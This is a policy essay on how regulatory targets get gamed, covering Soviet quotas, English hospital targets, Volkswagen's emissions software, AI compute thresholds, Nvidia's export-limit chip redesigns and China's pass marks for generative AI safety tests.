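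The extremal mechanism arises because a relationship that holds over the normal range may not hold outside it. Before Soviet planners set numerical goals, factories made a normal mixture of sizes, and the total weight of a factory's products was a useful summary of its productivity. Once weight became the goal, Campbell reports, a nail factory would make its largest nails. If the goal was the number of items, it would make its smallest. The weight goal led factories to make a mixture that planners had not seen before. The managers were also gaming the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that their mechanisms often occur together.

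In the causal mechanism, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains how this happened with the British money figures behind Goodhart's remark. Until 1971 the main banks ran a cartel that kept the gap between their lending and deposit rates constant. Economists had never seen the gap change, so they left it out of their equations for predicting the demand for money. In 1971 the authorities abolished the cartel and the ceilings on lending. Banks then competed for deposits by paying more for them, and the gap narrowed. At times a firm could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again.

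This inflated M3, a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing deposits. Over half a year in 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%. Goodhart thinks that much of the increase was artificial and meant little for the real economy. The reform had changed what growth in M3 indicated, so this could happen without anyone falsifying a figure. One of the Bank's tools for restraining lending made the problem worse by narrowing the gap further. The problem did not affect every measure of money, since a narrower one, M1, stayed close to what economists had predicted. Before the reform, Goodhart had recommended that the Bank concentrate on M1 because M3 would become misleading.

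People who talk about gaming usually mean the adversarial mechanism. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also help a burglar caught in the act get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell cites, believed that many of these confessions were false. In such cases, the clearance rate rose while the people who had committed those burglaries stayed free.

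A regulator needs to know which mechanism it faces, because the remedies differ. Averaging several years of results would make the surgeons' figures more reliable, but it would not make figures based on false confessions any more informative.

### Dividing effort between the aim and the test

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of people who have several tasks but whose rewards depend on only some of them. An invented example applies this to safety tests. Suppose a firm has ten units of effort to divide between r, real risk reduction, and t, work that only helps it pass a particular test. Its score is r + 2t, and the pass mark is 12. If the firm wants to pass with as little effort as possible, it spends six units on t and none on r. The regulator records a pass, although the risk has not changed.

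A conscientious firm that spends all ten units on r scores 10 and fails. To pass, it has to move at least two units to t, which leaves eight for r, and it has then spent ten units where its competitor spent six. A higher pass mark would make the problem worse, because at 20 the firm could pass only by spending all ten units on t.

Now suppose the regulator withholds the test questions, so that test-specific work counts for much less. The score becomes r + 0.5t, and the pass mark is 8. A unit of real work now raises the score twice as much as a unit of test-specific work, so a firm can pass with the least effort by doing eight units of real work and no test-specific work. A firm that did only test-specific work would score at most 5. A firm that did no real work under the higher pass mark therefore does eight units under the lower one.

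Even this better test has a drawback if it leaves something out. Suppose the firm used to spend five units on r and five on protecting its computers from thieves, which the score ignores. It now needs eight units for r, which leaves only two for security. Choosing different measures may not solve this. According to Bevan and Hood's summary of the 1991 result, neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent significant distortion when the measures omit important parts of a job. One well-known implication is that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward only the part of the job it can measure.

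Regulators can also discourage good work by raising a target whenever firms beat it. Soviet factory managers learned to exceed the plan only slightly, because this year's output would become next year's target. ARI's proposal to base federal minimum requirements partly on developers' published commitments could likewise give developers a reason to promise less.

The example assumes that the firm cares only about passing, which is too cynical for many organisations. St George's, an English hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. But Bevan and Hood worry that targets weaken this kind of honesty as people learn how much they lose by not gaming them. The conscientious firm in the example would learn this when it compared its ten units with its competitor's six.

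### Volkswagen's software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. The company's engineers had designed software that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car performed until the test ended. Gasser and colleagues describe this as adapting to the measurement regime instead of the regulatory objective behind it.

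In the example's terms, Volkswagen had made t extremely cheap, since the same software could work in car after car. More accurate instruments would not have caught the cheating, because the problem was that the software could recognise the test conditions, not that the test mismeasured the exhaust. Inspectors could have prevented this by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, when the software would have had no test to detect.

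The Volkswagen case was almost pure deception, so it shows little about how targets affect organisations that mostly want to do their job well. The English health service is more informative because the same targets produced both real improvements and gaming.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the government gave each English health service organisation, or trust, an annual rating. It combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a small number of key targets mattered most. The ratings were public, and managers whose trusts did badly had a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror". They collected both the official results and the evidence of gaming:

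| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients should spend no more than four hours in the department | The proportion staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or cancelled operations while their performance was being measured |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by the end of 2002–03 the worst managed nearly 70% | A third of trusts had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes |
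| Nobody should wait more than 12 months for planned hospital admission by March 2003 | Almost nobody in England was still waiting that long | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 trusts |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without the star ratings, and their waiting times had not generally improved. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland had waited more than 12 months, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The penalties also made a large difference to ambulance performance. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only after it became a key target in the ratings.

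The improvements were probably real but smaller than hospitals reported. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients had no reason to flatter the hospitals, so that rise is some evidence of a real gain. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, later had "no doubt" that the approach had reduced English waiting times.

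Some of the harm fell on patients whom the targets didn't cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate. The follow-up appointments correspond to the security work that the score ignored in the multitask example.

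The ratings were also a poor measure of the quality of care. A trust could have three stars and a dangerously bad clinical service, and a study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality.

### Whether every target fails

Such cases don't show that targets never work, though people sometimes conclude that they do. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. The true share may be higher, since investigators mostly found the gaming by chance or looked for one kind at a time. Their paper is more cautious than *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, a University of Oxford news item about a Guardian article, which reports them as finding that managing by targets "always creates gaming".

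Even if every hospital had gamed its targets a little, the targets could still have done more good than harm. A fair assessment compares a target with what would have happened without it, and in the rest of the United Kingdom many more people waited over a year. The government has to weigh that benefit against the harm to the patients who lost their sight. Bevan and Hood did not recommend abolishing targets, because the alternatives have problems too. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) likewise argues that metrics aren't all doomed to fail just because bad ones are common.

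Strathern's sentence is also stronger than the mechanisms behind it justify. Noise makes a top score less impressive, but half of the lead in the calculation above was still real. In the multitask example, a target produced no real work under one test and eight units under another. A target is likely to be useless or harmful when test-specific work takes much less effort than real work and nobody can tell the two apart. Rule-makers can often change at least one of those conditions.

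### What the defences cost

Most defences against gaming work by making it harder to know what the regulator will measure. They can therefore conflict with fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires before it penalises them. Companies can also find it harder to predict whether an expensive product will pass.

Secrecy is the most familiar defence, since schools use it in every exam. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, explains that it works when people understand the goal but not the details of the measurement. A student who knows the exam is on chemistry, but not which questions it contains, has a good reason to learn chemistry. If the student doesn't know the subject, secrecy only causes confusion. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people work out what evaluators look for and officials may leak the details.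 Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it.

The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, shows why a regulator might want to keep the threshold for an investigation secret. An analysis of past records found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified Shipman in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if the threshold had been public, Shipman would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. The monitoring might also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion, so there is good reason to treat a statistical signal as grounds for a visit and not as proof.

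An AI regulator could publish the dangers it tests for, the types of task and the pass mark, but withhold the questions. A developer would then know what its model must resist, but could not be certain of passing. The regulator could reduce that uncertainty by offering practice tests of similar difficulty. It would also need a way for developers to challenge a faulty question without seeing the whole test.

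Random audits give companies fairer notice, because the duty itself can be entirely public. Bevan and Hood compare them to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing whether a particular one is on. But audits deter gaming only if the penalty is large enough. If gaming a test saves a company $2 million, and the regulator audits one company in ten and always detects the gaming, the fine has to exceed $20 million. California's $1 million maximum for a single violation would be too low even if the state audited every company.

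The auditor also has to want to find manipulation. Goodhart notes that authorities often like to show that their targets have been met, and may overlook manipulation to do so. Bevan and Hood suspected something similar in England, where much of the data came from the rated organisations themselves. An outside evaluator discovered the cheating in Texarkana, which is why Campbell wanted permanent independent checks. In-person visits can also help, since staff often tell inspectors things that are hidden in the figures.

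Using several metrics reduces the temptation to neglect what any one of them leaves out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art count for nothing, so adding even a rough measure of them may protect them. More metrics don't always prevent neglect, though. The English ratings used about 50 kinds of targets, and the eye hospital still found something to neglect that they didn't count. Publishing several metrics can still give people fair notice, but each one adds work and makes it harder to tell what matters most. The metrics also need to have different weaknesses, because testing pupils in more subjects won't help if they can cheat on every exam in the same way.

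Some regulators might go further and randomly vary how much each metric counts. A company would then gain less by concentrating on any one metric, but two companies with identical results could get different ratings. Manheim warns that people may see this as unfair. It is also hard to justify fining a company because chance gave extra weight to its weakest result. Choosing at random whom to audit avoids this problem, since a compliant company loses only the time the audit takes.

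Setting the criteria afterwards is the hardest defence to get around, because nobody can prepare for a test that the regulator hasn't chosen yet. But it also gives people the least fair notice. They have to wait to learn how they did, and officials could pick criteria that favour their friends or justify a decision they have already made. Manheim suggests limiting this discretion by announcing a list of possible measures beforehand and letting an uninvolved third party decide later which to drop or how to weight them. A company has less reason to game a measure if it knows that gaming may get the measure dropped.

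Broad principles have much the same strength and weakness, since courts interpret them after the fact. A regulator could limit the unfairness by fining companies only for breaching duties it had published in advance, and using the criteria it sets afterwards just to decide which companies to inspect.

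## Compute and chip thresholds, and designs that stay below them

When a published law sets a numerical threshold, companies know exactly what number to stay below, whereas secret test questions and random audits make it hard for them to know what to aim for. The chipmaker Nvidia has openly designed chips to fall just below American export limits. AI developers could also keep their models just below the thresholds that determine which models a law covers, but there seems to be no public record of one doing so on purpose.

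### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the model. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

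An outsider who doesn't know those figures can estimate the total compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, but achieves only 40% of that because it often waits for data. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the outsider wrongly guessed 20%, the estimate would be half as large.

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability because developers know it early and the largest training runs have usually produced the most capable models. But compute is only loosely linked to danger. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, and predicts that the thresholds governments have designed will do little to reduce risk.

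### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

| | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Exceptions and other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and developers can argue for an exception above it |
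| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Incident reports and disclosures, plus a safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No case-by-case designation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Universities doing academic research are exempt |

Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

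In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers such factors as benchmark results, training data and the number of users. By Schauer's definition, the EU threshold is closer to a rule of thumb than a rule, since officials can depart from it in both directions. California's threshold is a true rule. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the state would have to change the law's definition to cover it.

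Both American laws take their figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Lawmakers can therefore set a separate threshold for a particular kind of danger.

### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the research institute LawAI, explains in general how such numbers fail. It borrows from AI research the distinction between what designers want, what they write down, and what the finished system does. In law, these are a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once people interpret and enforce it. A rule is misspecified if it relies on a proxy and its effects don't serve its purpose. A few errors, like those of a speed limit, don't make a rule misspecified.

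The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. Because they were never "in orbit", the treaty didn't apply to them, although they could approach the United States from directions its early warning radars didn't cover. The United States extended its warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly included these "fractional orbital" missiles.

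The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed with much less deliberate gaming. Congress expected people to copy music on digital audio tape, so it required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. Digital tape never became popular at home, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because it copied files from a computer. The court recognised that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but thought the wording was clear.

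Export controls on computers are a closer precedent for compute thresholds. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link many unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so any limit on a single machine was easy to get around. The government didn't replace the measure until 2006.

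LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and letting agencies update the threshold quickly. A purpose clause might have helped with the orbiting missiles, where the dispute was about the meaning of two words. It would have done little about clusters of computers, because a threshold of "195 million operations per second" cannot be read to cover a machine that performs 100 million.

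### Nvidia's redesigned chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The official text is *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips that Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on.

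Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Its replacement for China, the A800, had a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values. That gives a score of 4,992, the same as the A100's and above the limit. Nvidia had needed to lower only the transfer rate. It later did the same to the more powerful H100 and sold the result as the H800.

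| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate between chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 |

The transfer rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Cutting the rate by a third slows training by less than a third, because the exchange is only part of each training step. If a step on A100s takes eight seconds of calculation and then two seconds of exchange, the exchange takes three seconds on A800s, and the whole step takes 11 seconds instead of 10. Engineers can avoid some of that delay by having the chips exchange results while they are still calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with software designed to overlap the two.

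The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the limits in October 2023, about a year after setting them. It removed the transfer rate from the test, so a high processing score alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without this limit, a company could have sold several small chips, each below the processing limit, to do the work of one large one. The agency wanted to cover chips that had escaped the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

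Nvidia responded with another redesign. Under the new rules, a chip with a score of 2,400 or more escaped control only if its density was very low, while a chip with a lower score could be denser. In *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, an engineer's comparison of chips, Chiao (2023) noted that the rumoured H20 would fit within these rules. At 148 trillion operations per second, it scored 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold.

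Nvidia cut the H20's performance far more than it had cut the A800's. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, which made it a poor substitute for training large models. But it kept the H100's full transfer rate and had 96 gigabytes of fast memory, more than the H100's usual 80. Those features help most when a chip is running a finished model, because it then spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The 2023 limits worked reasonably well against training, but they left much of what matters for running a model unrestricted. This mattered more as developers found that models gave better answers with more computing power at the time of use.

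The Trump administration then stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 the president announced that China could buy the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

The rule that followed in January 2026 allowed case-by-case review of chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists a score of 15,832 for the H200, nearly seven times the H20's, and its figures imply about 20,800 for the MI325X. The government seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips, unlike in 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia designed new chips to stay within the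 limits.

The new numbers determined only who could apply for a licence. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Despite these approvals, a senior official told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", as *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family to China in the quarter ending in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026).

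### Redesign, rental and smuggling

Nvidia legally sold the A800, H800 and H20 while they were below the limits. It did so publicly, and officials could read the specifications. The A800 is still a fairly clear case of gaming, because Nvidia lowered a measured figure and left the chip's processing power intact. The H20 is a weaker case because Nvidia had to give up most of the processing power that worried the government.

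Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, because the controls covered only physical shipments. A Chinese developer could train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the rule also tightens licensing for chip sales to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

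Smuggling breaks export rules, whereas designing a chip to stay below a threshold complies with them. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. If it did, a better threshold would not have stopped it, because the chips were already above the limit. Smuggling calls for inspections and penalties, while regulators responded to the A800 by changing what the threshold measured.

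### How a model could stay below a compute threshold

A developer can make a small model more capable by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of text. It then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on that text. By the usual formula, training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below every threshold in the table. But if the large model uses 500 billion parameters, generating the text takes another 10^25 operations. Counting those operations would put the small model above the EU's threshold.

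Under the AI Act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's training compute. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Compute used to run a model doesn't count toward a training threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on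 one task. A threshold applied to each model separately would miss any danger that comes from the combination.

Training also becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's later models were also below California's threshold, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), although US government testing had raised concerns about their safety.

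Richer developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year, but developers couldn't be sure in advance whether their models would be covered.

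None of these cases shows a developer avoiding a threshold on purpose. DeepSeek had limited access to chips, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so both companies had good commercial reasons to make their models efficient. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, but they don't name any developer that has done so.

Frontier developers also have less incentive to stay below a threshold than Nvidia had. Nvidia could not sell its best chips in a huge market without redesigning them. A frontier developer that crosses a compute threshold has to do more testing and paperwork, which probably hurts it less than falling behind its competitors would. A smaller company has more reason to hold back. One that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations could avoid the EU's presumption by cutting its training data by slightly more than a sixth.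 If many developers deliberately stayed below the threshold, models should cluster just under it, but many developers don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates may be too rough to show the cluster.

### Whether to regulate models or companies

An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or expected to be about as capable as such a model would have been in 2024. The capability clause would have covered some efficient models, but it would have been hard for outsiders to check. An amendment removed that clause and added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this severely weakened the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's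 actual risks. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after the veto, defends thresholds as a way of choosing which models to test. A regulator would require dangerous-capability tests for every model above the threshold, but restrict a model only if the tests gave reason to. According to the article, testing every new model would catch a few more dangerous ones, but the cost would ruin many start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release, when it may be too late.

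Transformer accepts that models like o1 weaken the link between training compute and capability. It suggests also counting other kinds of compute, or bringing back a clause on similar capabilities, though it admits the clause is "a bit of a fudge". It is less worried about developers hiding large training runs, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. That argument doesn't apply to a developer that openly trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold.

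Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. In their example, the law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare this to American banking and insurance, where many rules depend on a company's type or size because products change quickly. A company's duties could then extend beyond its models to matters such as protecting a valuable training method from theft or checking staff who could sabotage its systems. Regulators would also avoid some awkward questions about compute, such as whether to count a failed training run or when an updated model becomes a new one.

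They reject using dangerous capabilities as a trigger because that would give companies a reason not to look for them, just as a promise of expensive safeguards would.

A developer might also game a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Accountants could still argue about what counts as AI research, but a company is unlikely to cut its research budget by half to avoid filing reports.

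The more serious objection is that cheap models may become dangerous. A company that spends $50 million on a model capable of helping with biological weapons would fall below a $1 billion threshold, and the model might well fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They suggest society would have to invest heavily in protecting itself from misuse. The EU's power to designate individual models would help if somebody noticed the danger and the developer was within the EU's reach.

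California already combines the two approaches, since its heavier duties depend on both a model's compute and its developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step, but their own threshold is based on research spending, which can give different results from revenue. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but has no products to sell would meet their threshold, yet California would not require it to write a safety framework, however large its models were.

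## Laws that require AI systems to be tested

A regulator can check a model's training compute or its developer's revenue without testing the model, but somebody has to test it to find out how it behaves. A law can require the developer to run tests, disclose the results or reach a pass mark. The choice between these requirements matters most when a model does badly.

Suppose a developer puts a set of restricted weapons questions to a new model, which answers 18% of them. If the law requires only testing, the developer has complied and can release the model without telling anyone the result. If the law also requires disclosure, the developer can still release the model but has to report the 18%, and customers or journalists may react. If the law sets a limit of 5%, the developer has to improve the model or keep it off the market.

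Lawmakers need the most knowledge to set a pass mark, because they have to choose the test, the scoring method and the acceptable level. They need less to require disclosure of test results, but a disclosure rule can discourage developers from running tests that might embarrass them, unless the law also says which tests to run.

| | What the developer must test | Who sees the results | Pass mark |
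|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Training data, generated content and refusals | The authorities, when the company files the service | 90% acceptable answers, plus two limits on refusals |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The model, including by adversarial testing | The AI Office | None |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The public, in summary | None, unless the developer sets one |
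| US federal framework | Nothing, but it can offer the model to the government for testing | The government | None, but a classified threshold decides which models the framework covers |

### China's pass marks

China has set unusually detailed pass marks. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The cybersecurity committee of China's standardisation agency, TC260, explained how to carry one out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, describes it as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. Companies submit their assessment report as part of filing a service with the authorities.

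The assessment begins with the training data. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. It also uses software to check at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

The company next tests the model, using questions it has written itself:

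| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% |

Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values", ranging from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. TC260 requires three versions of the content test. People judge the answers in one version, a keyword search checks them in another, and a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories)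 checks them in the third. The model being tested has to reach 90% in each version.

A model may refuse at most 15 of 300 legitimate questions, which makes the other marks harder to game. Without this cap, a model that declined every question would pass easily because it would say almost nothing risky. The 300 questions must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can't simply avoid politics.

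However, the 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while failing every question on one of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about promoting terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A model could answer all 50 unacceptably and still score 97.5%. A separate mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require larger banks. The minimum for some risks is only 20 questions, and a model that answers 95% of such questions acceptably would score below 90% on a set of 20 about one time in 13.

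TC260-003 is much less precise about catastrophic dangers. It tells companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It sets no number of test questions or pass mark for any of these.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued a national version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect in November 2025. Its main requirements include the 90% mark, but the question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The model test figures are unchanged, but a single software check replaces the separate keyword and classifier checks.

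A bookseller's catalogue gives the status of *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) as "recommended", so its practical force probably depends on how the authorities use it when companies register. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, writes in its introduction that fierce competition and rapid model releases make it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

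### What a Chinese pass can show

A company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal part of that assessment must sign the report. One person can sometimes fill two of these roles. The signatures make it harder for managers to deny knowing about a false report, but they don't make the assessment questions more demanding.

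The company also has considerable control over how hard the questions are. TC260 specifies the number of questions and the risks they cover, but two companies could write question banks of very different difficulty and both report 92%. Their scores would then be a poor guide to which model is safer.

GB/T 45654 suggests that companies prepare by building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then testing again. This is sensible safety work, but if the final assessment reuses the same questions, the score will probably overstate how well the model handles new ones. An independent agency could avoid this by writing its own questions after the company has finished training.

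A pass may also poorly predict what users will see. The test covers the model's raw output, before any filters, so a service with good filters could be safer than its score suggests. But users can also ask things that the company never thought to test. Companies must monitor a service after release and fix the problems they find, but the 90% mark applies only to the test. A regulator could compare test results with actual use by having independent reviewers grade a random sample of users' conversations, with personal details removed.

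A low score doesn't necessarily keep a service off the market. Under TC260-003, a company that misses some requirements reports that it has "partially met" them. It explains why and, where it has tried but failed to comply, how it plans to comply later. The document doesn't require the authorities to reject such a report, so a pass mark that looks like a strict condition may work partly as a duty to disclose.

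### Passing by trying again

TC260-003 sets a minimum sample size but doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw, so a model could pass by luck.

Suppose that 88% of a model's answers are acceptable, slightly below the 90% needed to pass. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, the expected number of acceptable answers is 880, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. The passing mark of 900 is about two standard deviations higher, so the model has roughly a 3% chance of passing on a single attempt.

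If p is the chance of passing once, the chance of passing at least once in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has about a 2.7% chance of passing on each attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 13% in five attempts, 42% in 20 and 74% in 50. A company could draw 20 fresh samples, report the best one and have a good chance of passing without improving the model or falsifying any answers.

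The calculation assumes that each sample comes from a very large pool of questions. If the company keeps sampling from the same bank of 2,000, and the model always answers a question the same way, the results vary less, and the chance of passing falls to about 0.4% for one attempt and 7% for 20. The company could avoid this by writing new questions, which TC260 recommends doing every month. The Chinese assessments also involve more than one check of the content, so a lucky pass on one would not be enough. But a company that could repeat each check separately would still improve its chances by doing so.

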